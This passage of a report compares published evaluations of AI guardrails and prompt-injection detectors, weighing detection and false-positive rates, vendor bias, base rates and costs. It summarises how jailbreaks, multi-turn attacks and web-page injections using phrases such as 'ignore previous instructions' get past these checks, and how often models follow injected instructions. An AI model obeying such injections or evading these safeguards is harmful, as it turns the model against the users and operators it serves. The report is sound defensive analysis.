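| LangKit, canary scanner | 13.0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.0% |

Given only the prompt, the tools detected between 13% and 84% of attacks, although every tool had the same tick for prompt injection. Rebuff, which had the highest detection rate, also flagged two-thirds of the harmless prompts and took 29 seconds on each one. Adding the application's instructions raised Lakera Guard's detection rate by 21 percentage points and more than doubled its false-positive rate. For some tools, the source of the attacks mattered even more. Given only the prompt, LLM Guard missed under 2% of the attacks generated by Garak and 88% of those generated by PromptMap.

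Palit and Woods took their attacks from published research, so they can't say how closely the prompts resemble what real attackers send.

Unit 42 tested the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms, finishing before 10 March 2025. It turned on every safety filter, chose the strictest settings and used the same underlying model throughout. It tried 123 jailbreaks that had already worked on at least one model. It also ran 1,000 harmless prompts, including code reviews, maths problems and general questions.

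| | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (92%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions and 25 were code reviews. All six harmless prompts Platform 2 blocked were code reviews, so a company building a programming assistant might see more false positives than these averages suggest.

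Unit 42 also tested the three output filters on their own, and they caught two, one and zero harmful answers. The model had often refused, leaving the filter nothing to catch. Unit 42 doesn't report how many harmful answers the model produced, so readers can't calculate the filters' detection rates.

Unit 42's article also advertises Palo Alto Networks' own AI security products. The test included none of those products, so Unit 42 could not favour them in the results, but it could still gain from showing weaknesses in the platforms' free or built-in protection. Unit 42 also withheld the platforms' names, so customers cannot use the results to choose between them.

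### Guardrails for agents

BELLS-O leaves out agents, but several other studies cover them. *OSGuard* (2026) tests guardrails on agents that operate a computer. The guardrail must classify each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. DeAction, a purpose-built guardrail running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 21% of the unsafe actions, while the same model with an ordinary prompt caught 48%. Both were usually right when they labeled an action unsafe, with precision of 82% and 77%. The most balanced guardrail in the test did better overall, with an F1 of 0.76 on unsafe actions.

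Guardrails for agents can also block too much. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that few attacks got past TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, but that in two attack scenarios the agent refused 89% and 95% of the time and completed about 1% of its tasks. A good guardrail would have blocked the attacker's part of the plan and let the agent finish the user's part. The study's purpose is to present a competing guardrail that does this, and it ran TS-Guard inside a framework designed for that competitor, so TS-Guard may do better elsewhere.

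In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested two general-purpose judging models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, on a related task, checking whether an agent had called the right function with the right details. Neither model was designed for this task. FlowJudge had a recall of 4% and GLIDER had 32%. Giving FlowJudge three worked examples raised its recall to 52%, but repeated runs on the same data often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

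### Languages other than English

Most of the tests above use English, and *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, suggests that English tests overstate how well the products work in other languages. Every model family it tested scored highest in English. BELLS-O suggests that jailbreak detectors also do worse outside English. When Waibl and colleagues translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, the median specialised detector caught 16.6% of them, compared with 80.2% for the median general model.

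Training a guardrail on the right languages can remove most of the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail for English and ten Indian languages, and reports an average F1 of 0.879 on prompts in the Indian languages and 0.891 in English. The developers tested their own model, but the result does show that poor performance in other languages isn't inevitable.

A guardrail's verdict can depend on the language of the user's request, even when the attack stays the same. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran 19 guardrails on 1,220 tool calls by agents. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. As a control, they also made trivial changes to the spacing of the English version, to see how often those changes alone would alter a verdict.

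Small models tended to miss more attacks after translation, and medium-sized ones to block more harmless actions. The largest drop in detection was 7.4 percentage points, for the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano on Amharic. The largest rise in false positives was 5.0 points, for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, also on Amharic. The strongest commercial models changed by about one point at most.

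These averages are small, but a few requests account for much of the damage. Translating one instruction into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. A customer who made that request would find the product nearly useless.

The most stable model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the user's request. At least on these examples, it wasn't using the request, so translation couldn't affect it. Such a guardrail might overlook an action that is wrong only because the user never asked for it. Both researchers work at Kontext, a security company, but none of the 19 guardrails is a Kontext product.

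### Tests that vendors run

Vendors publish many comparisons, and the sponsor's product usually wins. In all four vendor tests below, it came first on the main measure. Waibl and colleagues note that the vendor Guardrails AI's products also lead most categories in the company's own index.

NeuralTrust's comparison, published in July 2026, used 21,600 prompts in nine languages. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) reports a test by the vendor Alice with more than 28,000 prompts. GuardionAI's undated *Prompt Security Leaderboard* lists eight products but has scores for only four. All three comparisons include AWS's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure. The table gives each product's detection rate, then its false-positive rate.

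| Sponsor | Sponsor's product | AWS Bedrock | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 92.0% / 2.3% | 74.1% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% |
| Alice (Johnston) | 82.6% / 5.4% | 46.3% / 9.8% | 27.3% / 2.8% |
| GuardionAI (*Prompt Security Leaderboard*) | 84.6% / 16.3% | 5.7% / 0.3% | 27.9% / 2.4% |

In the fourth test, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their company's DKnownAI Guard with products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of attacks and flagged 9.6% of harmless items. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of attacks. The 1,018 items came from public datasets of malicious prompts, but the company's own staff relabelled them by hand, judged 166 to be harmless, and graded all the products against those labels.

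A sponsor can win without faking anything if it builds the test around the attacks it trained for, chooses the measure on which it does best, or publishes only good results. Alice came first on F1 and precision, but other products had higher detection or fewer false positives. NeuralTrust admits to a "home-field advantage" because it wrote the test to fit its own categories. It also says it compared products at matched false-positive rates, but reports rates of 2.3% for its own product and 0.0% for both competitors.

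BELLS, BELLS-O and the tests by Palit and Woods didn't include any of the four sponsors' products, so they can't confirm the sponsors' scores. Figures in a vendor's report that make its own product look bad may be the most believable. For example, NeuralTrust reports that its jailbreak detector catches 92% of attacks overall but 75% of those written as structured templates. It also reports that its prompt injection detector catches 81.1% of attacks on agents that browse the web.

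Vendor tests are less reliable evidence about competitors' products. Bedrock's detection rate ranges from 5.7% to 74.1% in the table, partly because NeuralTrust used Bedrock's most sensitive setting and GuardionAI used a middle one. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, an undated test by a consultancy, found much higher rates, with the AWS, Microsoft and Google products each blocking between 95% and 97% of automated attacks. It ran products in their default settings, with a language model and an output filter behind the input filter.

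### Which differences are large enough to trust

The studies use different attacks, labels and settings, so the results in the next table can't be combined into one ranking.

| Test | What it covered | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | 33 systems, four kinds of task | Leaders level on harmful content; median false positives of 50.4% (specialised) and 14.2% (general) on harmless prompts in jailbreak form | No agents, long conversations or real traffic |
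| Mariaccia and colleagues | Specialised products and general models | Some products caught almost no plainly harmful questions | Ran jailbreak detectors on direct questions |
| Palit and Woods | Seven products | Detection from 13% to 84% | 121 harmless prompts; 2024 versions |
| Unit 42 | Three cloud platforms | 53% to 92% of jailbreaks blocked; 0.1% to 13.1% of harmless prompts | Platforms unnamed; 123 attacks |
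| *Safety-Flag* | General models and four guardrails | General models flagged 32.9% of harmless items | Some guardrails may have trained on the test data |
| *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* | Injection in contracts | General models caught four times as much as the best guardrails | One type of document |
| *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* | Ten injection detectors, two judging models | Injection detection from 0% to 100% | No harmless emails or tables |
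| *OSGuard* | Agents that operate computers | Two guardrails caught 21% and 48% of unsafe actions | One type of agent |
| *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | Agents under attack | TS-Guard left about 1% of tasks completed | Developers of a competitor ran it |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | 19 agent guardrails, five translations | Changes of up to 7.4 points in detection | Translated only the user's request |
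| *UbuntuGuard* | African languages | Highest scores in English | Reports only F1 |
| *IndicGuard* | English and ten Indian languages | About one point of F1 between them | Developers' own test |
| NeuralTrust, Johnston, Li and colleagues, *Prompt Security Leaderboard* | Sponsor's product and competitors | Sponsor first on the main measure every time | Sponsor chose or labelled the prompts |
| Wavestone | Nine products | Three cloud guardrails blocked 95% to 97% of attacks | Undated; default settings |

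Some differences are too large for a change of method to explain. A jailbreak detector that catches under 1% of plainly harmful questions can't replace a content filter that catches over 90%. Products that make the same claim also differ widely on identical prompts. In Unit 42's tests, with both products at their strictest settings, Platform 1's input filter missed 58 of 123 jailbreaks and Platform 2's missed 11.

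Specialised attack detectors also had high false-positive rates in several tests. They flagged about half of the disguised harmless requests in BELLS-O, and several flagged more than half of Mozilla.ai's harmless prompts. In Alice's test, Deepset's free detector flagged 77% of the harmless prompts. The rate depends on which prompts the tester counts as harmless, but a buyer considering one of these detectors should expect false positives to be a problem until a test on the buyer's own traffic shows otherwise.

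The order of the leading content filters is much less certain. The top ten systems on harmful prompts in BELLS-O are within five points of each other, and changing how Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is counted would move it from first place to below the other nine. The tests also don't show that either specialised guardrails or general models are better overall. General models did better on jailbreaks in BELLS-O and on injection in contracts, but worse on injection in BELLS-O and on false positives in *Safety-Flag*. Published detection rates for AWS Bedrock range from 6% to 97%, so a buyer can't tell from these tests whether the product is good.

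## Why one product gets different scores in different tests

Lakera Guard, which Check Point now sells as AI Guardrails, has several published sets of error rates, and they disagree widely.

| Source | Date | Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | September 2025 | Not named | Above 98% | Below 0.5% |
| Palit and Woods | 2024 version | Their own prompts, sent alone | 50.1% | 5.7% |
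| | | The same prompts after the application's instructions | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| | | Public deepset dataset | 70.7% | 0.7% |
| Waibl and colleagues | 2026, default policy | Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| | | Prompt injection, average of two public datasets | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| | | Public deepset dataset alone | 91.6% | 16.0% |

The testers used different definitions, prompts and settings, and the product changed between tests, so the numbers could differ this much without anyone lying. Neither research team gives a version number, so the dates are the best guide to which version each team tested.

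### What counts as harmful

The 81.9% comes from harmless requests written in the form of jailbreaks. A user might ask for a recipe inside a role-play that also tells the model to ignore its rules. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt harmless because they "evaluate harmful intent rather than adversarial form". This makes sense for a company running a chatbot, because blocking the recipe denies a customer an answer and prevents no harm.

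The maker of a jailbreak detector can reply that its product is meant to catch the role-play. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* lists "any attempts to manipulate and exploit AI models" among the things its prompt defence detects, even when the troublesome instructions are unintentional. Check Point's *Prompt Defense* describes a detector that flags any text in which it finds a prompt attack. Flagging the recipe request is correct by that definition. Flagging it can also be useful, because an attacker can test a disguise on a harmless request and swap in a harmful one once it works, and an operator may want to know about the first attempt.

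Waibl and colleagues come close to using the second definition when they test prompt injection. Many attacks in the deepset dataset ask for nothing harmful, but a tool that lets them through still scores a miss. The benchmark therefore scores Lakera Guard largely by form on this task, but by intent on the other.

Some of the false positives, but not all, can count as correct detections under Check Point's definition. Lakera Guard flagged all 100 harmless requests hidden in structured text, such as fake policy files, and 94% of those inside psychological scenarios like role-plays. Many of those prompts are attempts to manipulate the model. But Lakera Guard also flagged 41% of harmless questions that came after a list of other harmless questions and answers, and 20% of harmless questions translated into less widely used languages. Those prompts contain no manipulation, so flagging them is an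 error under either definition.

### Which prompts the tester chose

A false-positive rate depends heavily on the harmless prompts behind it. The next table gives Lakera Guard's rate on each set.

| Harmless prompts | Number | Tester | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 399 | Palit and Woods | 0.7% |
| Written for four imaginary applications | 121 | Palit and Woods | 5.7% |
| Second public injection dataset | 1,367 | Waibl and colleagues | 12.8% |
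| deepset | 399 | Waibl and colleagues | 16.0% |
| Plain everyday requests | 300 | Waibl and colleagues | 20.3% |
| 100 requests in various disguises | 899 | Waibl and colleagues | 53.6% |
| One sentence in many disguises | 836 | Waibl and colleagues | 95.9% |
| Public jailbreak dataset | 210 | Waibl and colleagues | 96.2% |

The 81.9% is the average of the last three rows, with each set weighted equally. Weighting each prompt equally would give about 76%. The 20.3% on plain requests is harder to dismiss because those prompts aren't disguised.

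Something besides disguised prompts helps explain why Palit and Woods found so few false positives. They wrote 30 of their 121 harmless prompts using attack techniques, and Waibl and colleagues would also have labelled those 30 harmless. Lakera Guard flagged only about seven of the 121. Even if all seven were among the 30, that would be 23% of the disguised prompts, less than half the lowest rate for such prompts in the table. The disguises may have been milder, but the settings or the version probably mattered too.

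The choice of attacks affects the detection rate just as much. When Palit and Woods sent the prompts alone, Lakera Guard caught about 78% of the attacks from HouYi, a program that writes injections tailored to an application. It caught 58% of those from Garak, 33% of the handwritten ones and 14% of those from PromptMap. These figures aren't quite consistent with the overall rate of 50.1%, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the product would have looked fairly good in a test that used only HouYi and nearly useless in one that used only PromptMap.

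### Thresholds and default settings

Check Point's *Policies* describes four sensitivity levels for the product. L1 is "lenient", with very few false positives, and L4, the default, is "paranoid", with more false positives but very few misses. If a customer sends a prompt without naming a project, the product applies a default policy that runs all of Check Point's standard detectors at L4. Check Point warns customers to configure their own policies to avoid a high false-positive rate.

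Waibl and colleagues tested this default policy. Their results are a fair guide for a buyer who won't change the settings, but they don't show how well the product can perform after tuning. Check Point's figure of less than 0.5% is hard to reconcile with its own description of L4, so it probably comes from a more lenient setting. Palit and Woods don't give the threshold they used.

Besides looking for attacks, the default policy moderates content and checks for personal data and unknown links. It flags a prompt if any detector fires, so a harmless prompt that contains an email address could count as a false alarm in a jailbreak test. Customers can ask for a breakdown of which detectors fired, so a tester could score only the relevant one.

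A setting can also invalidate a result. In Detect mode, which lets a company monitor traffic without blocking anything, the product's main "flagged" field is always false, so a tester who relied on that field would record a detection rate of zero.

### How much context the tool receives

Lakera Guard caught more attacks when Palit and Woods put the application's instructions in front of each prompt, but it also flagged about 17 of the 121 harmless prompts, up from seven without the instructions.

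Part of the reason may be that an application's instructions look like a prompt injection, since both are commands telling a model how to behave. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* tells customers to send these instructions as a separate message marked "system", so that the detector doesn't mistake them for an attack. If Palit and Woods sent the instructions and the user's prompt as one block of text, the 14.0% may overstate the false positive rate of a correctly installed product. This could also explain some of the extra detections, because a detector reacting to the instructions would flag both attacks and harmless prompts.

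Context can also help for a better reason. A request for a customer's bank balance is normal in a banking assistant but suspicious in a translator, and a detector given only the request can't distinguish the two cases. With context, Lakera Guard's detection of Garak's attacks rose from 58% to 100% in the test, but its detection of PromptMap's rose only from 14% to 17%. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from judging requests by what the application is for.

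Check Point also advises customers to include earlier messages from the conversation. Both of these tests use only single prompts, so they leave that information out.

### Updates between tests

The two deepset results come closest to a controlled comparison, because both teams ran LLM Guard, an open-source tool, on the same 263 attacks and 399 harmless prompts.

| Tool | Tester | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
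|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Palit and Woods | 186 of 263 | 3 of 399 |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues | 241 of 263 | 64 of 399 |
| LLM Guard | Palit and Woods | 109 of 263 | 4 of 399 |
| LLM Guard | Waibl and colleagues | 106 of 263 | 3 of 399 |

LLM Guard's results barely changed, which suggests that the two teams ran the test in much the same way. Lakera Guard's results therefore probably changed because of the product or its settings. Both of its rates rose, as they would if the second team had used a lower threshold, but a product update could have had the same effect. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

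Check Point updates its detectors daily, and Palit and Woods had already recorded daily updates in 2024. Over about six months of their own project, Waibl and colleagues saw Lakera Guard's detection rate on harmful answers rise by 7.8 points and its false-positive rate on plain requests rise from 16.0% to 20.3%. They think a vendor update is the most likely cause, although they had also changed some of their scoring rules and removed 100 of the harmful answers.

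Most of the other systems were more stable. On harmful prompts, 17 of the 22 systems with an earlier result stayed within two points of it. But GPT-5.2's catch rate fell by 4.3 points, although its name includes a fixed release date, and Waibl and colleagues couldn't identify the reason. A rented model's behaviour may change even when its version name stays the same.

Two customers can also get different results on the same day. Lakera (2025) announced adaptive calibration, which learns what normal traffic looks like for each application and adjusts what it flags. A test account that sends thousands of attacks has unusual traffic, so a tester who leaves this feature on may be testing a product calibrated differently from the one a customer would use.

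### Familiar test data

A guardrail can score well on a public dataset because its maker trained it on the same prompts. This is called contamination, and the score then reflects memory as well as detection. Palit and Woods wrote their own prompts, and they suspected contamination because the tools were more accurate on deepset than on those prompts. They also thought deepset's attacks were simpler.

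Accuracy is weak evidence for this, because 60% of the deepset prompts are harmless, compared with 24% of the new prompts. Vigil, an open-source tool, had 61% accuracy on the new prompts and 77% on deepset, yet it caught a smaller share of the attacks on deepset. If its two error rates had stayed the same, the larger share of harmless prompts would have raised its accuracy to about 75%. Four of the eight scanners caught a smaller share of deepset's attacks than of the new ones.

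Lakera Guard's scores are more consistent with training on the deepset dataset. On deepset, it caught 70.7% of attacks instead of 50.1%, and its false-positive rate was 0.7% instead of 5.7%. But easier prompts would produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show that Lakera trained on the dataset.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the problem more directly by running ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The study did not include Lakera Guard. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it scored only 56.2% on the public prompts.

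These figures are also accuracies, and only ten of the new prompts were harmless. The different mix doesn't explain the gap between Qwen3Guard's scores, though, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

The new prompts also differ in style, as Young wrote many of them as professional requests with no openly harmful words. In one, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. Young counts this as an attack, but an honest supplier could send the same message, and the message alone gives a guardrail little basis for blocking it. Young acknowledges that the change in style could explain the drop, and that the study can't prove contamination.

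Waibl and colleagues tested direct harmful requests with 300 prompts they wrote by hand and 420 from existing datasets, two sets that differ less in style than Young's. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of the handwritten prompts and 97.9% of the others, a gap of 7 points compared with the more than 50 points that Young found. Lakera Guard caught 82.0% and 93.3%. All 24 systems did at least slightly better on the existing prompts, including general models not built as guardrails. Familiarity could explain part of this, since general models may have been trained on copies of the datasets found online, but the existing prompts may also be easier. Most of the drop that Young found therefore probably comes from the kind of prompt rather than from memorization.

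### Prompts written by a related model

Even new prompts can bias a test if a language model wrote them. In BELLS-O, rewording prompts cut Ministral 3B's score from 97% to 94%. The rewording changed only the 380 harmful prompts, out of 1,100, that a related model had written, so the score on those prompts fell by roughly nine points.

Waibl and colleagues attribute the higher first score to a fingerprint, a statistical pattern in a model's writing that related models can detect. To remove it, they had the prompt-writing model paraphrase about 7,000 human-written prompts, then trained a different model to turn the paraphrases back into something like the originals. They used this second model to reword the 380 test prompts. Only Ministral's score fell noticeably, so the rewording doesn't seem to have made the prompts harder in general.

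Selecting prompts with a model may cause a similar problem. Waibl and colleagues chose the best machine-written prompts using Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the systems they tested. Haiku caught 77.4% of the machine-written prompts and 57.8% of the rest, the largest gap of any system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. The researchers can't rule out that Haiku selected prompts that Claude models catch easily, but OpenAI's content filter had the third largest gap, at 9.9 points, so there may be another cause. Lakera Guard's gap was 3.0 points, close to the median, so there is no sign that machine-written prompts distorted its score.

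### Questions to ask before comparing two numbers

Two published error rates are comparable only if the answers to these questions match. A missing answer should count as a mismatch.

- Did the tester label a harmless request in the form of an attack as harmless or as an attack?
- Which attacks did the test include, and in what proportions?
- Where did the harmless prompts come from, and how many of them resembled attacks?
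- What threshold did the tester set, and which detectors were on?
- Did the tool receive only the user's message, or also the application's instructions and earlier messages? Did the tester send them in the format the vendor recommends?
- When did the test take place, on which version, and had the product adjusted itself to the tester's traffic?
- Could the vendor have trained the product on the test prompts?
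- Did a language model write or select any of the prompts, and is it related to a product in the test?

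## What an error rate means for a buyer's own traffic

Suppose a company's chatbot receives one million prompts a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A guardrail with a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% catches 98 attacks and misses two. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 5,000. So only about 2% of the day's alerts are real attacks, even though both rates look excellent.

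| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.5% | 98 | 2 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

Precision here depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies precision by about nine. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100%, with false positives still at 1%, would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

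### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The precision figures come from Bayes' rule, which combines a test's error rates with how common the thing it looks for is. Call the base rate B, the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F. Flagged attacks make up B × D of all traffic, and flagged harmless prompts make up (1 − B) × F. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

Precision = (B × D) / (B × D + (1 − B) × F)

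In the example, B is 0.0001, so flagged attacks make up 0.0098% of traffic and flagged harmless prompts make up 0.49995%. For half the alerts to be actual attacks, the guardrail would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless prompts.

People often judge a test by its error rates and forget the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to software that detects computer break-ins. Its first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

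Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to the alarms. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does.

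A low base rate also makes claims about the share of allowed prompts that are harmless sound better than they are. In the example, 99.9998% of the prompts that the guardrail lets through are harmless, but 99.99% of all prompts were harmless before the company installed it.

### How common attacks are

Companies rarely publish what share of their traffic is harmful. Axelsson had the same problem in 1999 and had to assume his base rate.

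In one of the few published measurements, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures show how rare a content filter's targets can be, although the messages aren't attacks. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate substantially.

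In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They found the phrases on 20,350 pages and, after checking the matches, confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Their search wrongly flagged only about one page in 100,000, but more than half of the flagged pages contained no injection.

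That base rate could be too low or too high. The keyword search misses injections in unusual wording, but many of those it found were attempts by site owners to protect their content or detect bots. The injections came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits.

The next table shows how precision changes with the base rate for the three pairs of error rates in the example.

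| Attacks per million prompts | 98% / 0.5% | 95% / 1% | 95% / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 8.9% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 49% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 96% | 91% | 99% |

Most test sets resemble the bottom row, so a buyer can't assume that the precision from a published test will hold on their own traffic. In Unit 42's test of 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, 95% of the prompts that Platform 2's input filter blocked were jailbreaks. With the same error rates but 100 jailbreaks per million prompts, 1.5% of the blocked prompts would be jailbreaks.

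### Attackers who try again

An attacker whose prompt fails can send another. If the guardrail misses a share m of attacks and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^n. For 20 tries, that chance is 64% with a miss rate of 5%, and still 33% with a miss rate of 2%. If the 100 daily attacks in the example came from five people making 20 tries each, a guardrail that misses 5% would let about three of the five through.

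If a guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a user who sends 20 harmless prompts has about a 10% chance of having at least one flagged.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate an attacker's chances. A guardrail usually gives the same verdict on nearly identical prompts, so repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing. A 5% miss rate can also be an average over very different attacks. If half the attackers use a method that never works and the other half use one that works 10% of the time, 44% of all attackers get through at least once in 20 tries, compared with 64% if every try had an independent 5% chance.

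Published figures for models under repeated prompt injection show this effect, though they measure the models' own resistance rather than a separate guardrail's. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives those for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Success in one try | Success in repeated tries | If tries were independent |
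|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate an attacker's chances, because people learn from what gets blocked. VentureBeat reported that when the security company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns of conversation. An attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of the guardrail, so that the first attack the buyer receives already works.

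The company partly controls how many tries an attacker gets. If an application ends a session after three blocked prompts in a row, an attacker with a 5% chance per try has about a 14% chance of getting through before the first cutoff. The limit helps much less if the attacker can open a new account.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A guardrail with a precision of about 2% can still be worth using. If it detects 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, it flags about 51 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. Ignoring the guardrail's price, blocking everything it flags saves the buyer money if a missed attack costs more than about 51 times as much as wrongly blocking a harmless prompt.

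A buyer can use the same reasoning to choose a threshold. Suppose a guardrail has a lenient setting with 95% detection and 0.1% false positives, and a strict setting with 98% detection and 0.5% false positives. Each day, the strict setting catches three more attacks and flags about 4,000 more harmless prompts. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 1,300 times as much harm as a false positive.

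The next table uses invented costs for two applications, a public chatbot and an agent that can move money. Each receives a million items and 100 attacks a day. A false positive in the chatbot annoys a customer, while one in the agent means an employee has to confirm a payment by hand.

| | Public chatbot | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed attack | $50 | $5,000 |
| Cost of a false positive | $0.10 | $1 |
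| Daily cost with no guardrail | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Daily cost on the lenient setting | $350 | $26,000 |
| Daily cost on the strict setting | $600 | $15,000 |

The chatbot should use the lenient setting and the payment agent the strict one, although they run the same product. The best setting also depends on the base rate of attacks. If attacks on the chatbot rose to 1,000 a day, the strict setting would catch 30 more of them than the lenient one, with the same 4,000 or so extra false positives, and would become the cheaper option.

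A missed attack does damage only if the model follows the injected instructions. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models web pages containing injections, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. At that rate, the average miss would cost the payment agent's owner $400 instead of $5,000, and the lenient setting would be cheaper. But most of those injections were crude templates, and someone trying to steal money would probably write a better one.

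Average costs are also a poor guide when a single failure could ruin the company. The developer Simon Willison (2026) advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even after a model resisted 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. Limiting the size of each transfer caps the loss from any one attack, whatever the guardrail's miss rate.

### What happens after a flag

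How much a false positive disrupts work depends on what the application does after a flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 0.4% false-positive rate for a guardrail that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The guardrail blocks a flagged action and tells the agent to find a safer way, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. If each flag ended the session instead, an agent taking 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of being cut off by mistake.

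A false alarm does even less harm when it only triggers a warning. When the same product finds a possible injection in a web page, it passes the page to the agent with a note to treat the content as suspect. The agent can still use the page if it is harmless, but a warning offers less protection than a block because the agent may follow a real injection anyway.

Having a person review every flag takes a lot of staff time when the base rate is low. At one minute each, the 5,100 daily alerts in the main example would take 85 hours, or the working day of about 11 people. The reviewers might also miss most of the attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject a coding agent's commands, and replaced one command in each session with a dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous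 commands overall, but their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is consistent with Axelsson's worry about ignored alarms.

If reviewers in the example did no better than those testers, they would stop only 13 of the 98 attacks that the guardrail flagged. Trained security staff reviewing alerts might do better than testers in an artificial project. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. Still, a buyer who plans to rely on human review should measure the reviewers' detection rate as well as the guardrail's.

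Logging a flag without acting on it doesn't disturb the user, but it doesn't stop an attack either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies that wait before responding. For a chatbot, waiting could mean acting only when the same account triggers a second flag. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the errors are independent, a second flag on a different prompt raises the chance of an attack from 2% to 79%. The real figure would be lower, because some honest users trigger false positives repeatedly. For example, several of a programmer's code reviews might trigger one of the filters that Unit 42 tested.

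### Latency and price

A guardrail with suitable error rates can still be too slow or expensive. Waibl and colleagues argue that a guardrail with 95% detection at a dollar and three seconds per call is a different product from one with 90% detection at a tenth of a cent and a tenth of a second. At the prices in their jailbreak test, checking a million prompts a day would cost about $383,000 a year with GPT-5.2 and about $40,000 with GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini was also somewhat faster, but it caught fewer attacks.

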